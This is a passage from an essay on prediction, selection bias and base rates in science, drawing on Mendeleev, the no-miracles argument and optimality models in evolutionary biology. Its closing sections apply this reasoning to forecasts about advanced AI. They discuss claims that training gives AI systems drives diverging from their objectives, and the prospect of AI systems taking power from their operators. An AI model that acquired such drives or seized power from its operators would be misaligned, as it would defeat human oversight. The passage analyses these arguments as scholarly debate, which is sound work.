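Predictions are also open to bias, because the people who test them may know what result to expect. *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* opens with a passage from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who points out that Einstein didn't know how the eclipse measurement would turn out, but the astronomers who made it knew what he had predicted. Testers can be biased for or against a prediction. The American astronomer Heber Curtis, who disliked relativity, had a photographic plate from a 1918 eclipse that agreed very well with Einstein's prediction. He averaged it with another plate that showed no effect and concluded that Einstein was wrong.

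Chemists may have given predictions more weight. Maher notes that after they found two of the elements Dmitri Mendeleev had predicted from his periodic table, they became much more confident that a third existed, although the table had grown only from 62 elements to 64. Brush agrees that prediction mattered in this case, but Worrall and the philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri disagree.

### Room to adjust

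Worrall has an explanation for why Mercury's orbit was such good evidence. Relativity contained no number that Einstein could have set to make the orbit come out right, so Worrall thinks it doesn't matter whether he had Mercury in mind. An astronomer who kept Newton's law could have blamed a cloud of dust near the Sun, but would have had to choose the density of the dust to suit the orbit. (Choosing among several sets of equations, as Einstein seems to have done, also gives a theorist some freedom, but much less than a number he can set to any value.)

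Howson used a simplified case to calculate how much this freedom weakens the support a theory gets from an observation. Suppose that a theory with nothing to adjust and the dust theory each start with a 10% chance of being true, and that the chance of observing the actual shift in Mercury's orbit was 20%, taking all theories together. The theory with nothing to adjust implies that shift, so its probability rises to 10% ÷ 20%, or 50%. The dust theory gave no more reason to expect that shift than any other, so its probability stays at 10%. We learn from the observation how dense the dust must be if it exists, but we gain no reason to think that it does. The calculation doesn't depend on when the shift was observed.

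A theory with no freedom to adjust its predictions can still end up less probable than a rival. If it had started with a 1% chance of being true, the same success would have raised that chance only to 5%, below that of the dust theory.

Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz (2014), in *Introduction*, report a related result from Schurz. If people can make a general theory fit every possible outcome of an experiment, then no outcome can confirm it. Eighteenth-century chemists came close to doing this with the theory of phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from burning things. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, some of them proposed that phlogiston has negative weight.

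Adjusting a theory is respectable if the adjusted version then gets something else right. Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to make Newton's law fit the orbit of Uranus. According to Worrall, the Uranus data Le Verrier used to do this don't support Newton's law, but the discovery of the planet, Neptune, does.

People on both sides of the argument about prediction can accept most of this. The philosopher Robin Collins, who wrote *Against the Epistemic Value of Prediction*, conceded that knowing a theory predicted its data can tell us something about how the theory is built. If we can see directly how much freedom the theorist had, we have less need to know when the data arrived.

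### How much room expected utility leaves

Ngo asked Yudkowsky about an agent whose sense of honour makes it turn down money. He later added that people often don't see ideas like honour as means to an end, and gave the instinct not to kill as another example. Yudkowsky replied that people are planning even in these cases, and that this shows how poorly they understand their own planning. He may be right, but it is hard to think of behaviour that a defender couldn't explain the same way. Whether the agent turns down the money or takes it, a defender can say the choice reflects how much it values honour.

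A defender can also adjust the agent's beliefs. Someone who rates getting soaked at −10 and carrying an umbrella at −2 should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. If she leaves it at home, a defender can say that she really rates a soaking at −5, or that she thinks the chance of rain is only 15%, and either change makes her choice fit the theory.

The theory does rule out some patterns of choices if we keep the utilities fixed from one choice to the next. Suppose someone chooses once between each pair of three fruits. Six of the eight possible patterns of choices fit some ranking of the fruits, so a person choosing at random would pass this test three times out of four. With ten fruits there are 45 pairs, and only about one pattern in 10 million fits a ranking. Passing that test would be impressive, although someone who always took the redder fruit would pass it without weighing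 any probabilities.

Choices between gambles test the rest of the theory. If you prefer a train ticket to a concert ticket, you should also prefer a 50% chance of the train ticket to a 50% chance of the concert ticket, if you get nothing otherwise. This holds whatever numbers represent your preference for the tickets, because half of the larger number is always more than half of the smaller one. Someone who preferred the chance of the concert ticket would violate one of the conditions of the theorem about gambles.

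A defender can still count an agent that fails these tests as maximising expected utility by describing the outcomes differently. For example, someone who pays to swap fruits in a circle may simply enjoy trading. In the extreme case, we could give a value of 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else, and then any behaviour would maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares leave room to fit even more behaviour when they say that real minds only approximate the ideal, unless they also say how closely.

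The Apollo programme therefore provides little evidence about expected utility theory. The theory is equally consistent with people going to the moon and with many earlier generations never trying, since those generations may have wanted other things or thought it impossible. Apollo is better evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that planning carries over to unfamiliar situations, because that claim doesn't depend on choosing anyone's utilities afterwards. But language and accumulated knowledge can also explain the moon landing.

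A theorist has less freedom when explaining the results of natural selection. Traits spread when they lead to more surviving descendants, so nobody can decide afterwards that selection was favouring something else. Yudkowsky argues that optimizing hard enough for results produces minds that plan, and that human minds show this. But selection has also produced bacteria and grass, which don't plan. To count humans as evidence for his claim without counting grass as evidence against it, he would have to specify in advance how much optimization is enough to produce planning.

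In his most useful example, a regulation stops a person who wants money from making it in the usual way, and he expects her to look for a way around the regulation. Her earlier behaviour shows what she wants, so her response to the regulation can test the theory. If there were an easy way around it and she gave up, that would count against his theory, unless he then decided that she had never much wanted the money. Brown and Young prevented this kind of reinterpretation in their maze experiment by fixing each agent's scores before testing them on held-back choices.

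## How selective retelling inflates the record of theory

In 1871 Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to describe three undiscovered elements. Chemists later found all three, gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886. In *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, Scerri and Worrall (2001) doubt that chemists were as confident of finding the third as Maher thinks, and say that if they were, they were right only by luck. Mendeleev made many other predictions, and perhaps most of them failed. Scerri and Worrall attribute his reputation for consistent success to selection bias.

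### Counting Mendeleev's elements

Mendeleev arranged the elements by atomic weight so that similar elements fell into the same column, and he estimated a missing element's properties from those of its neighbours. He illustrated the method with selenium, which chemists already knew. Its four neighbours are sulphur, arsenic, bromine and tellurium, and the average of their weights, as chemists then measured them, is

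(32 + 75 + 80 + 127.5) ÷ 4 = about 78.6

Selenium's actual weight is about 79.

Mendeleev later extended this kind of reasoning to gases lighter than hydrogen. In 1904 he noted that xenon is 1.56 times as heavy as krypton, krypton 2.15 times as heavy as argon, and argon 9.5 times as heavy as helium. Continuing the series, he guessed that helium is 23.6 times as heavy as the next lighter gas, which would then have an atomic weight of 0.17. He believed this gas was the ether and wrote that it seemed impossible to deny that elements lighter than hydrogen exist, but hydrogen is the lightest element.

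Scerri has published two counts of Mendeleev's predictions. The count in his 2007 book, quoted in Stewart's *Mendeleev's predictions* (2018), is eight successes and eight failures. In a comment on *Dmitri Mendeleev's lost elements*, a 2014 Oxford University Press blog post, he counted 18 predicted elements, of which chemists found nine. The longest list, in Lente's *Where Mendeleev was wrong* (2019), has 24 elements, of which chemists found ten. It seems to include two that Mendeleev marked with question marks in a draft and never published.

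| Predictions counted | Elements predicted | Elements found |
|---|---|---|
| The three famous ones | 3 | 3 |
| Those named together in the 1871 article | 9 | 7 |
| Scerri's 2007 count | 16 | 8 |
| Scerri's 2014 count | 18 | 9 |
| Lente's list | 24 | 10 |

The nine in the second row are the three famous elements and six others that Mendeleev named immediately afterwards as the most interesting to look for. His success rate ranges from 42% to 100%, depending on the list. Scerri and Worrall decline to give a total, because Mendeleev drew up at least 65 versions of his table and had better grounds for some predictions than for others.

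Mendeleev's three famous predictions, of gallium, scandium and germanium, can fairly be singled out without hindsight, because he described them in such detail in advance. He gave them ten pages of a 68-page article before anyone had found the elements. But he worked out the ether and coronium, two supposed light elements that don't exist, with just as much care. If they count too, three of his five detailed predictions were right.

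Stewart argues for a more generous score. He counts five of the failures as one repeated mistake, because they were all in a part of the table where Mendeleev had left no proper room for the lanthanides, a group of very similar metals. He also dismisses the ether and coronium as irrelevant to the rest of the table. This may be a reasonable way to judge Mendeleev as a chemist, but many of the successes also came from a single idea, and merging only the failures makes the score look better. A chemist deciding whether to spend years searching for one of the predicted elements would want to know how many of them existed, whatever the reason for the mistakes.

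Even a success rate of one half was impressive. Mendeleev predicted an atomic weight of 68 for eka-aluminium, his name for gallium, and the true figure is 69.7. He also made mistakes about elements that do exist. He expected gallium to melt at a temperature between the melting points of aluminium and indium, but it melts at about 30 °C. Still, someone guessing at weights and chemical properties would have done far worse, so the predictions support the periodic table. The usual story mainly exaggerates how likely his next prediction was to come true.

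Predictions that something exists are especially easy to remember selectively, because a discovery has a date and a discoverer, but nobody announces that a predicted element such as eka-niobium doesn't exist. By 1886, Mendeleev's famous predictions had all succeeded, while most of his others were still unsettled. Chemists didn't find francium, one of his later successes, until 1939.

### The missing number in the no-miracles argument

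Philosophers face a similar problem when they argue about science as a whole. Many accept the *no-miracles argument*, which Hilary Putnam made famous in the 1970s. According to this argument, the success of science would be a miracle if our best scientific theories were not at least roughly true. In 2000 Howson objected that the argument leaves out the base rate of true theories.

*On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* (Dyck, 2023) illustrates the objection with numbers. Suppose that a true theory has a 95% chance of succeeding, a false one has a 5% chance, and only one theory in 1,000 is true. Most successful theories would then be false, because false theories so greatly outnumber true ones. The table shows the calculation for 100,000 theories, first at this base rate and then at one in five.

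| | 1 in 1,000 true | 1 in 5 true |
|---|---|---|
| True theories | 100 | 20,000 |
| True theories that succeed | 95 | 19,000 |
| False theories | 99,900 | 80,000 |
| False theories that succeed | 4,995 | 4,000 |
| Chance that a successful theory is true | 1.9% | 83% |

Success has a likelihood ratio of 19 in both columns, so it is equally strong evidence in both. The difference comes entirely from the base rate. Someone who remembers Neptune and gallium but none of the failures will overestimate how common good theories are, and will be too ready to believe the next one that sounds as good, whether it is about planets or AI.

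### Three replies

Devitt argues in *The “No-Miracles Argument” Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy* that Howson's objection is about the wrong theories. Defenders of the no-miracles argument claim only that well-established theories, which scientists have tested thoroughly and broadly agree on, are mostly true, so it doesn't matter how often wild speculations are true.

Devitt is right that the base rate among all theories is the wrong one to use for a well-established theory. But he admits that defenders still have to show that most well-established theories are true, and he doubts that the no-miracles argument does this. He also points out that a theory has to succeed to become well established, whether or not it is true. So among well-established theories, success has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't help us pick out the true ones. His reply also doesn't help anyone judge a new theory,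 which isn't yet well established.

The philosopher Leah Henderson also objects to treating theories as if they were drawn at random. Devitt quotes her comparison with a medical test. If a doctor tests random people for a rare disease, most of the positive results may be false alarms. If she tests only patients with symptoms, a much larger share of them will have the disease, so a positive result is much more likely to be correct. Scientists similarly choose which theories to test, and they may be good at choosing.

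With the numbers in the table, careful selection could raise the base rate from one in 1,000 to one in five, which would raise the chance that a successful theory is true from 1.9% to 83%. It could also raise the base rate from one in a million to one in 1,000, a thousandfold improvement that would still leave nearly all successful theories false. Nyström (2025) argues in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?* that this is the main weakness of Henderson's reply, because knowing that scientists favour true theories doesn't tell us what share of the theories they test are true.

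Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a way to find that number in 2018. They suggested counting how many of the theories that scientists have tested in a field succeeded, including the ones that everybody has since abandoned. If true theories succeed 95% of the time and false ones 5%, then

share of theories that are true = (success rate − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05)

In the second column of the table, 23,000 of the 100,000 theories succeed. A historian could calculate from this 23% success rate alone that one in five theories was true. A much rougher result holds more generally. If true theories always succeed, and theories overall succeed more than twice as often as false ones, then a successful theory is more likely than not to be true.

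This calculation is very sensitive to forgotten failures. Suppose the histories of a field mention ten successful theories and ten failed ones. The success rate appears to be 50%, so half of the theories should be true. But if there were another 180 failures that nobody wrote about, the true success rate is 5%, which is what we would expect if none of the theories were true.

The calculation also depends on how often false theories succeed. Dyck points out that scientists discard clearly inferior theories early, so the false theories they do test may succeed fairly often. If false theories succeed 20% of the time instead of 5%, an overall success rate of 23% implies that only 4% of theories are true.

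### Nyström's assessment

Nyström defends the logic of this proposal against the philosopher Florian Boge, who asked why the success of old theories should be evidence about a new one. Boge imagined weather forecasters in ancient Greece, some of them fairly successful. Before trusting a new forecaster, we would want to know whether she used the same methods as the successful ones, not just that she also talked about the weather.

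Nyström replies that if we know only a theory's field, the field's success rate is the best estimate of the theory's chance of success. Anyone who knows more should use that information and say what it is, and it could raise the estimate for the new theory. If a field does well at first and then its theories start to fail, the estimate should fall. The earlier, higher estimate was still reasonable given what people knew at the time.

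Boge's other challenge is that several rival theories can make successful predictions even when they can't all be true. Suppose ten theories contradict one another and four make successful predictions. At most one of the ten is true, so at least three false ones succeeded. Nyström agrees that this is a problem for anyone who thinks false theories almost never succeed, but says it doesn't affect the reasoning from a success rate to a base rate. In this example, false theories succeed about a third of the time, so the historian should use that figure in the formula instead of 5%.

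Nyström concludes that the proposal is logically valid, but he doesn't claim that its premises are true. Someone still has to show that false theories rarely succeed and that the field's success rate is high enough. To find that rate, historians have to agree on what counts as a theory, a success and a field, and the field may have tested too few theories for the rate to mean much. Nyström thinks people who disagree about a small sample can wait for more tests, since enough new results should bring their estimates together. That is reasonable advice for a field that tests theories regularly, provided somebody records the failures.

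### Looking for a fair sample

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, think nobody can count, or even fairly sample, all the theories scientists considered on the way to the ones we have now. The theories in today's textbooks would be much easier to sample. But scientists included them largely because they succeeded, so almost all of them would count as successful even if many were false.

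Critics of the no-miracles argument have their own lists. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists later rejected, including the wave theory of light that relied on the ether. He said that for every successful past theory that we still think describes real things, one could find half a dozen that we now think do not. Laudan gave this ratio as his impression and didn't claim to have counted.

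Even if the ratio is correct, it doesn't show that success is poor evidence. Suppose again that true theories are 19 times as likely to succeed as false ones. Laudan's ratio would then result if about one past theory in 115 was true:

1/114 × 19 = 1/6

These odds mean that, among the successful theories, one is true for every six that are false. Success would still be strong evidence for a theory, but most successful theories would be false because so few of the theories people tried were true. Magnus and Callender therefore accuse both sides of the same fallacy. Critics can keep finding false theories that succeeded, and defenders can keep setting stricter standards for success, but neither can learn from this how many theories there were. The base rate may also be higher today than in the past if scientists have become better at choosing theories to test.

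Laudan's list is as selective as a list of triumphs. He was looking for theories that were successful but false, so he had no reason to record true theories that succeeded or false ones that failed. Citing only Vulcan and the ether to argue against trusting theory is the same mistake as citing only Neptune to argue for it. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that successful theories are always true, but a list of counterexamples, however long, can't show what share of successful theories are false.

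Peter Vickers has since compiled another list of successful theories that turned out to be false. Such lists can show that false theories sometimes make good predictions, but they have the same limitation as Laudan's for estimating a rate. Moti Mizrahi instead sampled theories at random, which prevents a philosopher from choosing only the cases that suit his argument. But a random sample can still include only theories that somebody recorded. If failed theories are less likely to be recorded, the sample will still make theory look too successful. Dyck warns that the gaps in the historical record are certainly not random, and that nobody has a clear way to measure or correct the resulting bias.

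Researchers also have to decide whether each theory was true, and they may disagree even when they agree on the facts. Dyck's example is the nineteenth-century wave theory of light. Laudan counts it as false because there is no ether, but another philosopher, Cornelis Menke, uses it to argue that successful theories tend to be true.

### Keeping failures on the books

Predictions are easier to score than theories, because we can often see whether an event happened without settling whether the theory behind it was true. But the score is fair only if people fix the list of predictions before they know the results. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for a similar reason, so that people can notice if a trial with disappointing results goes unpublished. Theorists could register their predictions in the same way.

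Each entry in the register would need a date, a statement of what would count as success, and a deadline. The deadline matters most for predictions like Mendeleev's, because without one a defender can always say that nobody has looked hard enough. Failed, withdrawn and unresolved predictions would all have to stay on the list. If the register counts only settled cases, quick discoveries will dominate it, as they did in Mendeleev's case in 1886.

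The register should also include the probability the theorist gave each prediction and, ideally, the probabilities that people with rival theories gave it. Otherwise someone could earn an excellent score by predicting that the sun will rise, while a theorist who was right about half of a set of very surprising predictions would look mediocre. Even a register with strict rules would be biased if theorists entered only the predictions they felt sure of. It would be better to ask all the theorists the same list of questions, written by somebody else.

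It is too late to register past predictions in advance, but historians can get closer to a fair record by scoring every prediction in a dated document instead of collecting memorable examples. They also need to choose the documents without looking at how the predictions turned out. A historian who chose the passage in Mendeleev's 1871 article would find seven successes out of nine, while one who chose his 1904 article on the ether would find that neither of the two light elements Mendeleev described in detail exists.

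## Optimality predictions in evolutionary biology

Unlike Mendeleev, who predicted substances, theorists of advanced AI want to predict what an agent will do. The established science closest to theirs is evolutionary biology, because biologists also predict behaviour by assuming that some process, in their case natural selection, has optimized it. Inherited behaviour that leaves animals with more descendants becomes more common, so after many generations animals should behave roughly as if they were trying to have as many descendants as possible.

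To build an optimality model, a biologist decides what the animal maximizes, what options it has and what constrains it. For a bird picking berries, the model might assume that the bird maximizes berries per minute, that it can stay at each bush as long as it likes, and that flying to the next bush takes two minutes. The biologist calculates the best option and then watches the birds. If they do something else, one of these assumptions may be wrong, or natural selection may not have found the best option. (Wentworth's prediction that bacteria suppress wasteful reactions is a model of this kind.)

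### Why some wasps have so few sons

Most species produce about as many males as females, and the British biologist Ronald Fisher explained why. If males are scarce, a newborn male can expect more offspring than a newborn female. Parents who tend to have sons then get more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. The same happens in reverse if females are scarce.

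In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, Hamilton (1967) pointed out that Fisher had assumed that males compete for mates across the whole population. But in many parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in or on other insects, the young mate where they hatched, and then only the females leave. If a single mother laid all the eggs, her sons compete only with each other to mate with their sisters. Once she has enough sons to fertilize her daughters, another son gives her no more grandchildren.

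Suppose that *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs on the same host and that their young mate at random. A mother passes on her genes through her daughters and through the females her sons mate with. Let *x* be the fraction of her eggs that are sons, and *c* the fraction for each of the other mothers. Her success per egg is then

(1 − *x*) + [*x* ÷ (*x* + (*n* − 1)*c*)] × [(1 − *x*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *c*)]

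The first term counts her daughters. The second multiplies her sons' share of the matings by the number of females on the host. A fraction *c* can last only if a mother who departs slightly from it does no better, so the slope of this expression must be zero when *x* = *c*:

−1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *c*) ÷ (*nc*) − 1/*n* = 0

Solving for *c* gives Hamilton's formula, *c* = (*n* − 1) ÷ 2*n*. A lone mother should have almost no sons. With two mothers, sons should make up 25% of each mother's offspring, and with five, 40%. As the number of mothers grows, the fraction approaches Fisher's one half.

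An example with two mothers who lay 12 eggs each shows why selection favors 25% sons. Each number in the table is the number of a mother's daughters plus the number of her sons' matings.

| | Neighbour has 3 sons | Neighbour has 6 sons |
|---|---|---|
| She has 3 sons | 18 | 14 |
| She has 6 sons | 16 | 12 |

When the two types share a host, the mother with six sons gets 16 and the mother with three gets 14. But whichever type her neighbour is, a mother gets two more with three sons than with six. Natural selection depends on how a mother does relative to the whole population, so mothers with three sons become more common.

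Hamilton checked the formula by simulating the genetics of two mothers on a computer. The stable fraction came out between 0.205 and 0.215 instead of 0.25, and he didn't know why. The discrepancy arose because the wasps' sons develop from unfertilized eggs and their daughters from fertilized ones. Under this system, inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, which makes daughters more valuable. Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, worked out the result both for this system and for ordinary inheritance. With the correction, the formula gives 0.214 for two mothers and 0.379 for five.

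### How the formula fared

Hamilton supported the theory with more than two dozen kinds of insects and mites in which brothers usually mate with sisters. Nearly all of them produce very few males. In one mite, a typical brood has a single male, which usually mates and dies before it is born. Naturalists had already reported these facts, so the theory accommodated them rather than predicting them. But the formula has no number that Hamilton could have adjusted to fit them.

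He also had evidence against the rival idea that species produce few males because this helps the population grow. That idea predicts that males will be rare wherever one male can mate with several females. In one group of bark beetles, a male attracts up to eight mates, yet the beetles produce equal numbers of sons and daughters, and many males die without mating. Those beetles mate only after leaving the place where they grew up. Males are rare in species where siblings mate before leaving, including one in which only 21 of 196 beetles were male.

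The first comparison with an experiment was less exact. Females of *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae, produced 20% sons under normal conditions but 59% when an experimenter crowded them onto hosts that other wasps had already used. The formula never gives more than 50%, and Hamilton claimed only that the effect went in the direction he expected.

Biologists later ran a much larger test on fig wasps. A few mothers crawl into a fig, lay their eggs and usually die there, so researchers can count the mothers and their offspring. In *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, Greeff and Kjellberg (2022) collected 36 data sets on 25 species. The fraction of sons should rise with the number of mothers, and it fell in only two of 33 data sets for figs with two mothers and one of 25 for figs with three. After allowing for inbreeding, they found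 that the average fraction of sons was 0.015 too low with two mothers and 0.043 too low with three. Lone mothers averaged about 12% sons. This fits the prediction of "just enough" sons only loosely, because nobody knows exactly how many males it takes to mate with all the females and chew a way out of the fig.

*Beyond sex allocation*, a review of research on parasitoid wasps, credits Hamilton's theory with "enormous predictive success". Greeff and Kjellberg think biologists have exaggerated how closely it fits, partly because a much simpler rule produces similar numbers. Suppose each wasp lays 10 sons and then only daughters, and a fig has room for 100 eggs. A wasp alone in a fig has 10% sons. If two share the fig equally, each lays 50 eggs and has 20% sons, and if five share it, each has 50%, even if none of them notices the others. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative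 adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, found that five species do lay mostly sons first. When they killed the mothers after one hour, 66–70% of the offspring were male, compared with 14–21% when the mothers lived out their lives.

This rule can't be the whole explanation, because in 13 species mothers sharing a fig lay more sons each than lone mothers do. In two of these species, experimenters added females that couldn't produce offspring, and the fertile mother still laid more sons. Natural selection may also have favoured laying sons first because it usually gives good results.

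Greeff and Kjellberg conclude that wasps clearly have few sons because of local competition for mates, but that the evidence for precise adjustment is not very convincing. This may be because a mother loses much more from a large error in the number of sons than from a small one. With 100 eggs, a lone mother who has 10% sons produces 90 daughters, 80% more than if half her eggs were sons. But when two mothers lay 210 eggs each, the best number of sons for each is 45, and a mother who has anywhere from 42 to 48 loses at most about 0.1% of her success. Differences between figs easily hide a loss that small.

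### Animals that stay too long

The biologist Eric Charnov published his marginal value theorem in 1976. It predicts when an animal should leave a patch of food it is depleting, assuming the animal maximizes its rate of energy gain. Suppose a bird finds 10 berries in its first minute at a bush, then 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the next four minutes, and the next bush is two minutes away.

| Minutes at the bush | Berries | Minutes including the flight | Berries per minute |
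|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 18 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28 | 6 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 30 | 7 | 4.3 |

The bird should leave after three minutes, because a fourth would yield only 4 berries, less than the 4.8 per minute it can average by moving on. If the flight took six minutes, the bird should stay for four.

Animals often behave broadly as the theorem predicts, such as by staying longer in richer patches. *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) reviewed 26 studies that tested its exact predictions, and the animals deviated from them in 23. They mostly stayed too long in 19 studies and left too early in two. If errors in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided towards staying would happen about once in 9,000 times. Some errors were large; bluegill sunfish stayed 4–157% longer than predicted. In one study,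 though, 11 of 12 starlings matched the prediction.

Nonacs thought such a consistent error must mean that the model left something out. Dunning (1988), in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, lists some of its assumptions, including that animals forage at random in an environment that repeats itself. Nonacs was more concerned with what the model omits, such as predators, hunger and the search for mates. He simulated animals foraging in patches, some of which hid a predator that could kill them. The longer such an animal survives in a patch, the safer that patch is likely to be, and moving to another carries its own risks. The simulated animals did best by staying longer than the theorem predicts.

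This is a sensible explanation, but Nonacs already knew which way the errors went. Other researchers have explained them by assuming that animals try to ensure they get enough food, instead of the most food. In the berry example, staying one minute too long reduces the bird's berries per minute by less than 3%, so even a small gain in safety could make the extra minute worthwhile.

### A mammal that lived like a termite

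Ants, termites and some bees and wasps are eusocial, meaning they live in colonies where a few individuals breed and sterile workers help them raise their young. In the early 1970s, biologists knew of no eusocial vertebrate. The American zoologist Richard Alexander thought that parental care and a protected nest were the main conditions for eusociality. His critics asked why birds and mammals, which care for their young so well, had not evolved it.

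Alexander responded by working out what a eusocial vertebrate would be like. The National Center for Science Education's *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality* (1997) lists the 12 parts of his description. The nest would have to be safe, expandable, and close to plenty of food that the animals could reach at little risk. Few logs are big enough for a colony of vertebrates, so the animal would live entirely underground, which suggested a mammal, specifically a rodent. It would eat large roots and tubers. Its main predator, perhaps a snake, could enter the burrow, but one or a few defenders could stop it. The soil would be hard clay, in a part of the tropics with wet and dry seasons, probably the open woodland or scrub of Africa.

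Alexander described this animal in lectures at several universities in 1975 and 1976. At one of them, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him that it was a perfect description of the naked mole-rat, and suggested that he contact Jennifer Jarvis, who studied African mole-rats. In 1981 Jarvis reported that naked mole-rats are eusocial. Gadagkar (2021) says in *The Unlikely Stardom of the Naked Mole Rat* that Alexander's lectures influenced Jarvis.

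The National Center for Science Education's article compares Alexander's prediction to the prediction of Neptune. Alexander's prediction was risky. Zoologists already knew where naked mole-rats lived and what they ate, but not how their colonies worked, and his description picked out this one species from thousands of mammals. However, its 12 parts don't count as 12 separate successes, because many follow from one another. Alexander was also describing what a eusocial vertebrate would be like if one had evolved, so if nobody had recognized the animal, he could have said that none had evolved.

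Stanton Braude, who wrote the article, later helped correct the popular account of these animals in *Surprisingly long survival of premature conclusions about naked mole-rat biology* (Braude, Holtze and colleagues, 2021). He and his colleagues report that at least one other African mole-rat species is eusocial, and probably several more, but they find no evidence that a common cause made burrowing rodents social. Social life is more common among mammals that live above ground, and it doesn't depend on how dry the habitat is or how much food there is. Alexander's explanation may therefore not be general, even though his prediction fit the naked mole-rat.

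### Replacing one story with another

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) accused biologists of treating every feature of an organism as something natural selection had designed. They said that when one adaptive explanation failed, biologists usually replaced it with another without asking whether the feature had a purpose at all.

One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a study of mountain bluebirds. The biologist David Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates most fiercely the first time. Barash reasoned that a male has more to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid, because another male could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have got used to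 the dummy. Barash could have tested this by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid.

Other researchers repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and found that the males never attacked their mates after examining the dummy. They suggested that eastern bluebirds have trouble finding new mates, so a male that drove his mate away might not find another, and they said both studies were consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory was if it couldn't fail. Expected utility theory has the same problem if a theorist adjusts an agent's values after every surprising choice.

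The biologists Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith defended optimality models in 1990. They argued that biologists use these models to test their ideas about what an animal maximizes, what it can do and what limits it, not to test whether natural selection produces the best possible result. Biologists assume that it does, within the constraints. If a prediction fails, they should revise their ideas about the animal and test the new version.

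This is a good answer when somebody tests the new version. Wasps of the genus *Sclerodermus* have extremely few sons even when many mothers share a host, which contradicts Hamilton's formula. *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* (Iritani, West and Abe, 2021) showed that cooperation between related mothers could favour even fewer sons than he predicted. According to *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* (Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues, 2023), explanations based on cooperation correctly predict the direction of the deviation in *Sclerodermus* but not its size. The paper proposes instead that some mothers stop others from producing sons. Gould and Lewontin complained about replacing one story with another in this way, but here each version makes numerical predictions and can fail.

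Parker and Maynard Smith's answer also means that a successful model gives only limited evidence that selection optimizes, because the model is built on that assumption. In 1994 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a way to test it. Biologists would build a model in which natural selection is the only evolutionary cause, and compare its numerical prediction with what each individual does. By doing this for many traits, they could find how often selection alone was enough to explain the trait, which would give a base rate for optimality models.

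Testing individuals matters because an average can match a prediction that no individual follows. If half the mothers in a species had 10% sons and the other half had 40%, the average would be the 25% that Hamilton's formula gives for two mothers. Greeff and Kjellberg say that fig wasp researchers have mostly reported averages. *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis* (Pannebakker, Watt and colleagues, 2011) reports one chromosome region that affects the fraction of sons and three others with weaker effects. So wasps of this species inherit different tendencies, and selection has not given them all a single best strategy.

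Hamilton's theory did better than Charnov's mainly because he had less to guess. He counted copies of genes passed on, which is very close to what natural selection favours, whereas Charnov used energy as a substitute. A wasp can choose the sex of each egg by fertilizing it or not, so she faces few constraints. Experimenters can also test the theory by changing the number of mothers. And a lone mother who produces far too many sons loses nearly half her possible daughters, while a bird that stays too long at a bush loses very little.

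### From natural selection to training

The objective in an optimality model is easier to specify for AI than for biology, because engineers write down the loss or reward that training is meant to improve. The options and constraints are harder to specify, because nobody can list the behaviours that gradient descent could find in a large network or say how close it gets to the best one. Mathematical results about optimal policies don't provide this information.

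If training resembles natural selection in this respect, optimality models should work best for behaviour that comes up often in training and has a large effect on the reward. Biologists have argued that fig wasps depart further from the best fraction of sons in situations they rarely meet. Few AI systems get a real chance during training to take power from their operators, so predicting whether they would do so is like predicting the fraction of sons a normally solitary wasp would produce in a crowded fig. An AI system that plans could work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, which wasps presumably can't, but its plans would serve whatever drives it had acquired, and those might not match the reward.

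Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that AI systems' drives won't match the results they were trained for. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving descendants, but it gave them a desire for sex and a taste for sugar and fat, which helped their ancestors survive when such food was scarce, rather than a single overriding wish for descendants. In a richer world, people with the same drives eat ice cream and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares say that training will similarly give AI systems drives that went along with good results in training but will no longer do so once the systems have more power. They also think these drives will be practically impossible to predict.

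Some fig wasps show the same pattern on a small scale. Females of one species produce more sons when females of another species are in the fig, although the two species' sons won't compete with each other. The wasps evolved a rule that works when all the wasps around them are their own species.

Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and nothing that the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behaviour. They compare selection to training a learning program that then trains a network of its own, so it is not surprising that the goal set for the program is a poor guide to what the network ends up doing. They think gradient descent is more like learning during a person's life. For example, a child raised where everyone thinks it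 wrong to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

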